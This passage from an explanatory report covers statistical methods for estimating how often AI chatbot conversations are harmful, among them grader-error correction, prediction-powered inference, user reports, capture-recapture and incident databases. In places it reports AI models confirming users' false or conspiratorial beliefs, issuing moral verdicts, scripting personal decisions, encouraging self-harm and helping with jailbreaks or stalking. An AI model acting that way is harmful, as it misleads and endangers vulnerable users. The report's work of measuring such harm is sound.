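Suppose a grader flags 13,000 of the million conversations, or 1.3%, and has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The corrected harm rate is (1.3 − 0.5) ÷ (90 − 0.5) = 0.89%, or about 8,900 harmful conversations. The grader flagged about 8,000 of these and missed about 900. It also flagged about 5,000 harmless conversations, so nearly two in five flags are false, even though the grader correctly clears 99.5% of harmless conversations.

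Suppose the developer then releases a safer model and the flag rate falls to 0.4%. The formula gives (0.4 − 0.5) ÷ (90 − 0.5) = −0.11%, which is impossible. A grader with a false positive rate of 0.5% would flag about 0.5% of conversations even if none were harmful, so the real false positive rate on this traffic must be lower than the developer thought. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to study how similar reviews of scientific papers are to each other, sets any negative result to zero. Reporting a harm rate as zero would be misleading, and an upper limit is more informative, because the data show only that the rate is too low for this grader to measure.

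To find that limit, the developer needs to know how precisely it has measured the grader's error rates. Suppose people checked the grader and found that it flagged 5 of 1,000 harmless conversations and 45 of 50 harmful ones. With a flag rate of 1.3%, each row below varies one error rate over its 95% interval and keeps the other fixed.

| | Result of the check | 95% interval | Corrected harm rate |
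|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.16–1.16% | from 1.27% down to 0.15% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 78–97% | from 1.03% down to 0.83% |

With a flag rate of 0.4%, a false positive rate of 0.16% would give a harm rate of about 0.27%, so the safer model's rate could be that high.

False positives matter more than missed harm because about 99% of the conversations are harmless, which gives the grader far more opportunities to raise a false alarm than to miss something. Dobi and colleagues put the relative error of an uncorrected flag rate at

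false positive rate ÷ harm rate − (1 − sensitivity + false positive rate).

As harm becomes rarer, false positives inflate the flag rate by a proportion that grows without limit, whereas missed harm can lower it only by the share that the grader misses. If 0.1% of conversations are harmful and the grader has a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the flag rate is about 90% higher than the true harm rate.

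Human checks should therefore concentrate on harmless conversations. In the example, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. Checking 10,000 harmless conversations instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error to 0.09 points, but checking 500 harmful ones instead of 50 would hardly change it.

Very low sensitivity can also make the true rate uncertain or impossible to recover. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that monitored transaction agents in live use and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one set of conversations it flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the rate. Where it did flag something, a flag rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of 29–56%, depending on the assumed error rates. The paper gives this range as a rough illustration.

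### Error rates that do not carry over

Checking a grader is expensive, so a developer may want to reuse last year's error rates for this year's model. But the correction for grader error divides by sensitivity minus the false positive rate, so it magnifies any mistake in those rates, especially for a weak grader. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), that difference was 0.53 when Gemma 4 31B judged one model's answers to biology questions and 0.18 when it judged another's. Using the error rates from one model's answers for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

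A much smaller change matters when harm is rare. If a new model's style raises the grader's false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.7%, a flag rate of 1.3% corresponds to a harm rate of 0.67%. A developer that still assumed a false positive rate of 0.5% would report a harm rate of 0.89%, which is a third too high.

Error rates also differ between kinds of text. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared language models with human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku wrongly flagged as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments without the word "you" and 51% of those that used "you" or a similar word at least four times. People address each other more often deeper in a thread, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human labels showed a slight fall. Correcting Haiku's labels with a single pair of error rates for all comments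 more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points.

Haiku did not over-flag "you" in chatbot dialogues, but a harm grader may still over-flag some kinds of conversation. A developer that publishes harm rates by topic therefore needs the grader's error rates for each topic. Suppose the grader's false positive rate is 2% on personal conversations and 0.25% on all others, which averages 0.5%. Correcting with the average still gives the right overall harm rate. But if the developer uses the average to correct the rate for personal conversations alone, the estimate is 6.5% when the true rate is 4.9%.

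### Pinterest's measurement system

Pinterest has run a grader-based system daily for over a year, across several of its content policies. Dobi and colleagues describe how it estimates the share of views that go to posts violating a policy. Each post therefore counts in proportion to its views.

1. **Sampling.** Each post's chance of selection is proportional to its views × (risk score + a small constant). The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. Posts without a score can receive the day's median, and the constant keeps every post's chance above zero.
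2. **Weighting.** The system divides each sampled post's views by its chance of selection. If two posts have the same number of views and one is ten times as likely to enter the sample, that post counts a tenth as much when it does.
3. **Labelling.** A language model that can also read images receives the post and a policy description that experts have reviewed. It returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. The team tunes the instructions to produce few false positives while keeping sensitivity above a minimum.
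4. **Checking.** Before launch, the team compares the model with a "gold set" that policy experts have labelled, and compares its estimated rate with one based on the majority vote of three human reviewers. A metric launches only if the differences are within set limits. Afterwards, people review a random part of each day's sample, and the team retests the model on updated gold sets.

The estimate is

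Σ (views × violation ÷ chance of selection) ÷ Σ (views ÷ chance of selection),

where "violation" is 1 or 0. The risk scores affect only which posts the system samples, so outdated scores make the estimate less precise without biasing it. In a simulation, severely degraded scores widened the 95% interval by 63%.

Sampling by risk raised the share of violating posts in the sample 6 to 11 times, compared with sampling by views alone. But a developer can give the risk score too much weight. In the simulation, multiplying views by the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, while multiplying them by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as the narrowed one, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result.

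Pinterest normally publishes the rate without the Rogan-Gladen correction. It applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric needs to detect. The grader in the running example is well past the first threshold, since its false positive rate of 0.5% is almost four tenths of the measured rate of 1.3%. Just below that threshold, up to a tenth of the measured rate may be false positives, which is tolerable for following a trend but less so for deciding whether a model meets a fixed limit.

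False positives push up the measured rate, so the team checks a sudden rise before accepting it as real. It has the model label the same posts again and sends the most influential ones to experts.

User reports would be cheaper to collect, but people under-report many harms, and rare violations produce too few reports to show a trend. Pinterest's measured rates correlate only weakly with confirmed reports. The random sample includes violating posts that nobody reported, and using a language model makes it affordable to label enough posts every day. Dobi and colleagues put the cost at less than a tenth of that of a fully human process.

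A developer could use almost the same design for conversations. The human checks would be its weak point, because reviewers can also skip conversations when validating a grader.

### Combining many grades with few human labels

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the grader's error rates. Prediction-powered inference, which appeared in 2023, uses them to correct the average grade directly. Labels and grades are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the estimate is

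flag rate over all conversations + average of (label − grade) over labelled conversations.

A poor grader makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the labelled conversations are a random sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that survey statisticians already knew the formula as the difference estimator.

Suppose the grader flags 1.3% of all traffic, and people judge every conversation in a random sample of 2,000. They find 22 harmful ones, or 1.1%. The grader flags 32 of the same 2,000, including 20 of the 22 harmful ones. The corrected estimate of the harm rate across all traffic is 1.3% + (22 − 32) ÷ 2,000 = 0.8%.

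The developer could also treat the grader's flag as a usage margin, since it knows how many conversations have a flag and how many don't. Post-stratification then gives

flag rate × harm rate among flagged + (1 − flag rate) × harm rate among unflagged.

In this sample, 20 of the 32 flagged conversations and 2 of the 1,968 unflagged ones are harmful, so the estimate is 0.91%. The last column below gives the typical random error for samples of this size when the true rate is 0.89%.

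| Method | Estimate from this sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.10% | 0.21 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.77% | 0.19 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.80% | 0.17 points |
| Grader's flag as a margin | 0.91% | 0.14 points |

Using the grader's flag as a margin makes 2,000 labels as informative as about 4,500 labels would be without a grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no labels this method is as precise in large samples as the best-tuned version of prediction-powered inference. It also proves that even untuned prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect. In its estimates of how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about three times as wide as those from the best methods.

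The Rogan-Gladen estimate can be worse than an estimate from the human labels alone. In the example, this happens if the grader's false positive rate exceeds about 0.6%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested seven language models as judges of chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from the human labels alone.

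The developer should not check the grader on the same labels used to train it. Song and colleagues did this with house prices, using 1,000 labelled cases to check a prediction model that had also been trained on them. For three of the four quantities they estimated, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time. Adjusting a grader's instructions to fit a set of labels, then checking it on those labels, carries the same risk.

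### When labelling depends on the outcome

Song and colleagues also tested what happens when the labelled cases are not a random sample. Their data covered house prices, incomes, night-time light and road length at 46,418 locations, along with predictions of all four from satellite images. Because they knew every price, they could hide most of them and compare each method's results with the truth.

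They made high-priced locations 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to be labelled as the others, and set the cutoff for a high price at either the 60th or the 80th percentile. They then estimated how prices related to income, light and roads with six methods: ordinary analysis of the labelled cases, prediction-powered inference and four of its variants. None of the six remained valid. The bias generally grew as labelling depended more strongly on price, and moving the cutoff had no clear effect. Some estimates happened to be close to the truth, but no method was consistently close.

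The experiment estimated relationships between variables rather than a rate, but the reason for the failure is the same. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average error among labelled cases matches the average error among all cases. The two can differ when labelling depends on the outcome. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to labels missing at random, but not to labels missing not at random.

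A harm grader fails in a similar way if the developer validates it only on conversations that reviewers were willing to judge. In the earlier example of 10,000 sampled conversations, 33 of the 6,000 labelled conversations and 62 of the 4,000 skipped ones were harmful, for a true rate of 0.95%. The developer compares the grader with the 6,000 labels and finds a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. The rows below differ only in how the grader performs on the skipped conversations.

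| Performance on skipped conversations | Flag rate | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered | Flag as margin | Flag and topic as margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as on labelled ones | 1.35% | 0.95% | 0.91% | 0.73% | 0.92% |
| Sensitivity of only 60% | 1.16% | 0.74% | 0.72% | 0.64% | 0.77% |
| False positive rate of 1.5% | 1.74% | 1.39% | 1.30% | 0.92% | 1.10% |

In the first row, Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer even though reviewers avoided harmful conversations. This left fewer harmful conversations in the validation set, but the grader still caught 90% of them. Lee and colleagues show that, in general, the correction stays valid when the share of positive cases differs between the validation set and the traffic, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. Using the flag as a margin was the most precise method with random labels, but here it is the most biased. It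 assumes that flagged conversations are harmful equally often whether or not reviewers labelled them, but half of the labelled ones are harmful, compared with 63% of all flagged conversations.

The other two rows are at least as plausible. Reviewers may skip long conversations in which harm builds up gradually, and the grader may miss that harm for the same reason. Rogan-Gladen then gives 0.74%. Reviewers may also skip unpleasant but harmless fiction that the grader flags, in which case Rogan-Gladen gives 1.39%, which is off by slightly more than the raw rate and in the opposite direction. The validation results are identical in all three rows, so the developer gets no warning of either error.

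*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) shows how to evaluate a prediction model from selective labels, such as repayment records that exist only for approved borrowers. The method requires that selection depend only on recorded features, and this condition fails when a reviewer closes a conversation because of its content.

### The grader's flag rate as a margin

Even so, the grader's flag is a much stronger margin than any feature in the usage log. In the example, the flag accounts for about 55% of the variation in whether a conversation is harmful, compared with 2% for topic.

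The last column of the table gives the estimates from post-stratifying on topic and flag together. If the grader performs equally well on skipped and labelled conversations, the estimate is 0.92%, compared with 0.82% for topic alone and 0.73% for the flag alone. Topic corrects for the personal conversations that reviewers skipped, and within each topic the flag corrects for much of their tendency to skip harmful ones. But in the other two rows, the combined estimate is slightly further from the truth than the estimate from topic alone. Adding the flag helps only if the grader works about as well on skipped conversations as on labelled ones.

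A developer that doubts this can use the grader's score as the proxy in a proxy pattern-mixture model. It could also use the flag as a shadow variable, if the flag is linked to skipping only through harm. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) tested a similar idea in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, using customer-service dialogues with some ratings missing. Once the actual rating was known, a language model's assessment of the dialogue did little or nothing to help predict whether the customer had left one. Using these assessments narrowed the range of possible average ratings by about 89%.

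That result is less encouraging for harm, because a reviewer decides whether to skip a conversation by looking at the same text as the grader, while a customer's reasons for leaving a rating may have little to do with how a model would read the transcript. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found no usable shadow variable in two sets of credit data, and argues that this was unavoidable because the lender had chosen borrowers by predicting repayment from applicants' characteristics. Any characteristic it used had therefore also influenced who got a loan. A grader's flag has the same weakness if reviewers skip conversations because of the features that trigger it.

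Human labels from a random follow-up sample of skipped conversations make the shadow-variable assumption unnecessary, because they measure the grader's performance where reviewers had left no labels. The grader also makes such a sample more efficient. In the first row of the table, it flags about 75 of the 4,000 skipped conversations, and these contain 56 of the 62 harmful ones. With a budget of 400 follow-ups, the developer can have people judge all 75 and a random 325 of the rest. The estimated harm rate is then

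(33 + harmful among the 75 + 12 × harmful among the 325) ÷ 10,000,

since each of the 325 represents about 12 unflagged conversations. The standard error is about 0.13 points, compared with 0.25 for 400 follow-ups drawn without the grader. If the grader catches only 60% of the harm among skipped conversations, the standard error rises to about 0.19 points, but the estimate is still right on average. Yue uses the same principle to audit toxicity labels. The language model's scores help decide which comments people label, and the known selection probabilities keep the estimates unbiased however wrong the scores are.

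Without the 325 unflagged conversations, the developer would have no evidence about how much harm the grader misses among the conversations that reviewers skipped. The developer will be most tempted to leave these out, since people will probably find nothing harmful in them. If people find 56 harmful conversations among the 75 flagged ones and none among the 325, the estimate is 0.89%. But finding none in 325 is compatible with a harm rate of up to 0.9% among unflagged skipped conversations. A rate of 0.9% would add 36 harmful conversations and bring the total to 1.25%.

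## Estimating harm from user reports

Users sometimes notice harm that reviewers and automatic graders can't see, because they know what happened after they followed the model's advice. A report button also covers every conversation and costs almost nothing to run. But although the log shows when a reviewer hasn't judged a conversation, it doesn't show why a user hasn't reported one. The conversation may have been harmless, or the user may not have noticed the harm, minded it or bothered to report it.

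User reports are positive-only data. They identify some harmful conversations, but the huge number of unreported conversations includes both harmless and harmful ones.

### One total for two unknowns

Suppose that in the week of the running example, users report 240 conversations that reviewers then confirm as harmful. This count depends on three quantities:

confirmed reports = conversations × harm rate × reporting rate.

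The reporting rate is the share of harmful conversations that a user reports. The usage log supplies the number of conversations, so the developer can calculate

harm rate × reporting rate = 240 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.024%.

The number of user reports per conversation depends on both the harm rate and the share of cases users report, and it cannot separate the two. If users report harm in 0.024% of conversations, the harm rate could be 0.024% with every case reported, or 2.4% with one in a hundred reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes the same problem in public counts of AI incidents, which rise when people use AI more, when each use becomes more harmful, or when people become more likely to report harm.

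More detailed usage totals don't help, because each added category gives one new equation but two new unknowns. With three topics, the three report counts and three usage totals are known, but the three harm rates and three reporting rates are not. Weighting by topic corrected part of the error from skipped reviews, but it doesn't help here. Every conversation with a confirmed report is harmful, so the harm rate among these conversations is 100% in each topic and under any weighting.

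To find the reporting rate, the developer needs an estimate of harm that doesn't depend on reports. The random follow-up of skipped conversations put the harm rate at 1.53%, or 15,300 harmful conversations, so the reporting rate is 240 ÷ 15,300 = 1.6%. The 95% interval for the harm rate, about 0.95% to 2.4%, gives reporting rates from 2.5% down to 1.0%.

The table below divides these totals by topic, assuming that skipped conversations are about 2.4 times as harmful as labelled ones in every topic. The split of reports across topics is invented.

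| Topic | Conversations | Confirmed reports | Reports per 100,000 | Estimated harmful | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 400,000 | 60 | 15 | 545 | 11% |
| General | 450,000 | 90 | 20 | 2,960 | 3.0% |
| Personal | 150,000 | 90 | 60 | 11,800 | 0.8% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 240 | 24 | 15,300 | 1.6% |

The estimated harm rate is nearly 60 times as high in personal conversations as in technical ones, while the rate of reported harm is only four times as high. Such differences in reporting are plausible, because a programmer knows at once when the model has deleted their files, but someone whose false beliefs the model has confirmed may be grateful.

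If the reporting rate were stable, a developer could easily follow a trend using reports, since a constant bias cancels out when comparing two periods. But suppose a redesigned button raises the reporting rate from 1.6% to 2.0%. The same 15,300 harmful conversations then produce 306 reports, and a developer that still assumes the old rate will estimate 19,500. The developer therefore has to repeat the random review from time to time, especially after changing the model or the interface.

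Another way to estimate the reporting rate is to use a group of conversations that were all harmful. Suppose a bug once made the model recommend the same dangerous dose of a medicine in 500 conversations, and users reported 10 of them, or 2%. At that rate, 240 reports would mean 12,000 harmful conversations, with a range of about 6,600 to 25,000 from chance alone. The calculation assumes that users report a wrong dose as often as they report other harms.

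A developer makes a similar assumption if it trains a classifier to tell reported conversations from unreported ones and treats the result as a harm detector. The classifier's score reflects the rate of harm multiplied by the rate of reporting, so in the example it would rank technical conversations too high and personal ones too low.

### Anthropic's disempowerment study

Few developers have published harm rates for both a random sample and a sample of user feedback. The January 2026 study by Sharma and colleagues is useful here because they ran the same classifiers on both.

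The random sample contained 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. After a small model had screened out the irrelevant ones, a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of disempowerment potential:

- **Reality distortion.** The model confirms false or unfounded beliefs. In one cluster of severe cases, it told users that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them.
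- **Value judgment distortion.** The user hands moral judgments to the model, which may declare a partner "toxic" and say that the user must leave.
- **Action distortion.** The user lets the model make or script personal decisions, for example by sending a romantic message exactly as the model wrote it.

The team also looked for signs that this kind of harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent. The rates by severity come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

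| Kind | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

The rate of moderate or severe potential ranged from under 1% for software to about 8% for relationships, and was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture. The chart in Anthropic's summary shows a higher rate for relationships, about 9.5%. Software development made up about 40% of conversations. These topics can't serve as post-stratification groups as they stand, because many conversations must belong to more than one topic. The shares of the five largest topics alone add up to about 135%.

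About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as being in an acute crisis. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with more vulnerable users.

The severe rates depend heavily on the grader's false positives. Severe reality distortion makes up about 1% of the conversations that passed the screening. If Opus wrongly rated one in 200 of those conversations as severe, about half of the reported cases would be false. Opus and a human rater each rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Their ratings were the same 74% of the time and within one level of each other 96% of the time. Fifty conversations are too few to rule out a false positive rate of one in 200, and they came from the feedback data, where the grader's error rates may differ. Sharma and colleagues say that the study does not provide high-precision estimates. The large differences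 between topics are more reliable than the exact figure of 0.076%.

### Satisfied users of harmful conversations

Claude's users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than this average.

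A developer that treats a thumbs-down as a report would therefore look in the wrong place. Among thumbs-down interactions,

share with the problem = share with the problem among all rated × (thumbs-down rate with the problem ÷ overall thumbs-down rate).

The overall thumbs-down rate is 20.2%. If 5% of all rated interactions have the problem and 15% of those get a thumbs-down, only 3.7% of thumbs-down interactions have the problem. A reviewer who reads thumbs-down interactions would therefore find fewer cases than one who reads the same number of rated interactions picked at random.

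In conversations with signs of actual harm, the thumbs-up rate fell well below average when users seemed to have acted on the model's moral judgments or scripts, often with regret, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. User feedback can therefore reveal harm that people come to recognise, but users who still believe the model have no reason to complain.

Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing absolute rates in the feedback data with those in general traffic because the samples differ. Screening passed 21.6% of a sample of 5,000 rated conversations but only 7.35% of random ones. These figures allow a rough test of weighting. Weighting the rated conversations so that the share passing screening matches the random sample multiplies the rate of any problem found only after screening by 7.35 ÷ 21.6, or 0.34.

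| Problem | Rated conversations | After weighting | Random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild reality distortion potential | about 5% (November 2025) | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Moderate vulnerability | about 4% (November 2025) | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Signs of actual reality distortion | about 1% (August 2025) | 0.34% | 0.048% |

Weighting brings the first two rates close to those in the random sample but leaves the last one about seven times too high. The periods don't match exactly, and August was near the peak for actual reality distortion, so part of the gap may reflect a real decline. The gap may also arise because people with dramatic experiences are especially likely to click a button, a bias that weighting cannot correct.

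Trends in feedback are hard to interpret for the same reason. Disempowerment potential in rated conversations rose over the year, even within the topics where it was most common, so changes in topic shares cannot explain all of the rise. As models got better at ordinary tasks, people may have complained less about simple failures, which would leave a larger share of feedback about personal conversations. The measured rate could then rise even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

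Some users who want harmful output even praise it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied feedback that people write in the chat itself, such as "Great job!", in WildChat and a second public collection, LMSYS. From each collection, they compared 1,000 prompts that led to praise, 1,000 that led to criticism and 1,000 chosen at random. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average. The team read some of them and found that users tended to praise the model for answering inappropriate requests. In LMSYS, many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreaks, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and users praised the answers to encourage more like them.

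The difference in toxicity was small, the conversations involved older models, and the software that detected feedback often made mistakes. The pattern still matters for some harms. If a user asks for help stalking someone and gets it, the victim never sees the conversation and cannot report it.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives a reason not to dismiss user feedback altogether. In the study, two models revised answers that real users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. Seeing it raised the share of cases in which the larger model fixed the problem from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's share from 26% to 53%. An AI judge then compared pairs of revisions in which only the one based on feedback had fixed the problem. It preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for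 the smaller one.

Another model labeled which revisions had fixed the problem, and on real conversations its labels agreed only weakly with a person's. Most of the faults were ordinary errors rather than harms. Still, the result suggests that users notice some problems that automatic graders miss, so a developer may learn more by combining user reports with automatic flags than by using either alone.

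### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, can estimate the number of harmful conversations from two incomplete lists of them. Researchers use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then check what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose that besides the 240 reported conversations, the developer has 2,000 that a narrow safety filter flagged and reviewers confirmed as harmful. Sixty conversations are on both lists. The filter thus caught 60 of the 240 reported conversations, or 25%. If it caught the same share of all harmful conversations, there were 2,000 ÷ 0.25 = 8,000 of them. In general,

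total = reported × flagged ÷ on both lists = 240 × 2,000 ÷ 60 = 8,000.

The harm rate would then be 0.8% and the reporting rate 3%. The developer doesn't need to know the filter's sensitivity in advance, because the overlap provides it. Allowing for chance variation in the overlap, the estimated number of harmful conversations ranges from about 6,500 to 10,200.

The follow-up sample, however, gave an estimate of 15,300. The capture-recapture estimate is so much lower because the formula assumes that, among harmful conversations, being reported is unrelated to being flagged. Blatant harm is easier for both users and filters to recognise, so blatant cases often appear on both lists, as in this invented division:

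| Kind of harm | Harmful | Flagged | Reported | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 3,000 | 1,000 | 160 | 53 |
| Subtle | 12,300 | 1,000 | 80 | 7 |
| All | 15,300 | 2,000 | 240 | 60 |

Within each row, reports and flags are unrelated. If they were also unrelated across all rows combined, about 31 conversations (240 × 2,000 ÷ 15,300) would be on both lists. The actual overlap is nearly twice that, which cuts the estimate almost in half.

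Reviewers read every conversation on either list, so they can grade how blatant each one is, and the developer can do the calculation separately for blatant and subtle cases. This gives about 3,000 blatant and 11,400 subtle cases, or 14,400 in total. But only seven subtle cases are on both lists, so even allowing for chance alone, the true number of subtle cases could be anywhere from about 5,800 to 28,000.

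Separate calculations also miss harm that has no chance of appearing on either list. If the filter never flags agreement with a user's delusions and users never complain about it, adding 5,000 such conversations to the week would leave both lists and the estimated number of harmful conversations unchanged.

The estimate can also be too high. If users mainly report problems that software cannot detect, as the results of Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest they sometimes do, the lists will overlap less than chance would predict. With 20 shared conversations instead of 60, the estimate would be 24,000. Poor matching also raises the estimate, to 9,600 if the developer fails to recognise 10 of the 60 shared conversations, perhaps because users reported one message and the filter flagged another. If user reports trigger the filter, the overlap grows and the estimate falls, so the developer should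 count only flags that would have occurred without a report.

A third list, such as emails to customer support, would let the developer estimate how strongly each pair of lists is related. The developer would still have to assume that no further relationship links all three, and couldn't use the data to test that assumption.

A random sample makes a better second list, because its selection doesn't depend on whether a user reported the conversation. But harm is reported too rarely for this to work well with a sample of 10,000 conversations. At a harm rate of 1.53% and a reporting rate of 1.6%, only two or three of them would be both harmful and reported, even if reviewers judged every one. Dividing the number of reports by the estimated number of harmful conversations, as above, is far more precise.

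### Drug reactions, crimes and bird strikes

Drug regulators also depend on voluntary reports, and most side effects go unreported. Since regulators seldom know the reporting rate, they often compare the share of each drug's reports that mention a particular side effect. If 25% of reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 10% for other drugs, the ratio of 2.5 is a reason to investigate. If people underreport all of that drug's side effects equally, the ratio stays the same.

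A developer could compare two models in the same way. Suppose the old model had 300 confirmed reports, 30 of them about self-harm, and the new one has 120, again with 30 about self-harm. The self-harm share has risen from 10% to 25%, the same ratio of 2.5, but only because reports of other harms fell from 270 to 90. Such ratios can help a developer decide which conversations to read, but they don't provide a harm rate.

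Criminologists can measure under-reporting more directly. The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks a random sample of people whether they have been victims of a crime and whether the police were told, which gives both the amount of crime and the share reported. A developer could ask a random sample of users similar questions. If there were 200,000 users and each of the 15,300 harmful conversations involved a different one, a survey of 2,000 would include about 150 of those affected, enough for a rough estimate of harm. Only two or three of them would have reported it, so the number of reports should still come from the log.

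Some users would not respond to the survey either, and it works only for harms that people recognise. Most burglary victims know they were burgled, but the users who gave a thumbs-up after adopting false beliefs would probably answer that nothing had gone wrong.

Some reporting systems capture nearly all incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that US authorities receive reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% that others had also submitted.

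These shares show that capture-recapture can mislead when one reporter knows what another has done. Air traffic staff reported 14% of the collisions in the database, other sources reported 93%, and 7% were reported by both. The formula gives a total of 14 × 93 ÷ 7 = 186% of the database, which would mean that only 54% of collisions were reported. The gap may arise because staff don't report collisions that the pilot has already reported, which makes the overlap too small. The two sets of figures may also cover somewhat different collisions.

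Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from several groups, since each may know about different incidents. They also note that people are less willing to report to an agency that may fine them. Similarly, a developer that uses reports to discipline its own staff could lower the reporting rate and mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

### Public incident databases

Outsiders who cannot see a developer's reports often turn to public databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six stages at which an incident can drop out:

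1. **Detection.** Someone has to notice the harm.
2. **Attribution.** They have to recognise that an AI system contributed to it.
3. **Recording.** Someone has to make a record, and the record has to survive.
4. **Disclosure.** The record has to reach a person who reports it.
5. **Capture.** The database has to pick up the report.
6. **Scope.** The incident has to fit the database's definition.

Losses compound across the six stages, so if half of incidents passed each one, only one in 64 would reach the database. In practice, the share varies greatly. A shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking user may make the news the same day, while a credit model that penalises certain postcodes unnoticed, in a country with little press coverage, may never be reported.

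The paper's own example shows the scale of the loss. It estimates from usage figures that AI systems encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million US conversations in 2025. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers contribute to, had six matching entries about individuals for that year. The two numbers measure different things, since most of the 4 million conversations probably led to no injury that a newspaper could report. The estimate is also rough because it applies ChatGPT figures to all chatbots. But no plausible correction would bring the numbers close together.

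Even counting the entries is difficult. Six other matches were safety tests or general articles, and two of those articles described harm on such a large scale that they brought an automated count for the year to between 10,014 and 110,025. A database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, can count a single event more than once because it groups news stories within a four-day window, so later coverage can appear as a new incident.

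Incident counts could still be useful if they rose and fell with actual harm. This can be tested for self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, as well as the distance driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these mandatory collision reports with the AI Incident Database over 85 months. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12. Allowing for late news coverage raised it to 0.20 at best, which was not statistically significant.

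The team also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", separately for each source. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore

(15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

This result is poor partly because the database is sparse. It contained no incident in 46 of the 85 months, so its phase in those months was "no evidenced occurrence", which could not match the state's data because that phase never applied to them. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times. The test compares monthly phases, not individual collisions, so it doesn't show what share of collisions reached the database.

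Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can learn more from the same incidents. By reading the individual reports, they identified when the companies Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise stopped, and two of these events matched important changes in risk. But they had also analysed the mandatory reports, so the test was not blind. The date a company started driving is also better evidence of exposure than of danger per mile.

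The distance driven provides the denominator. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed about the same while incidents per million miles fell, although the decline was small enough to be due to chance. For chatbots, a developer's usage totals could serve as the denominator, but no law requires companies to report every harmful conversation. California's law on advanced AI, for example, covers only a handful of developers and events such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and it doesn't require the reports to be public.
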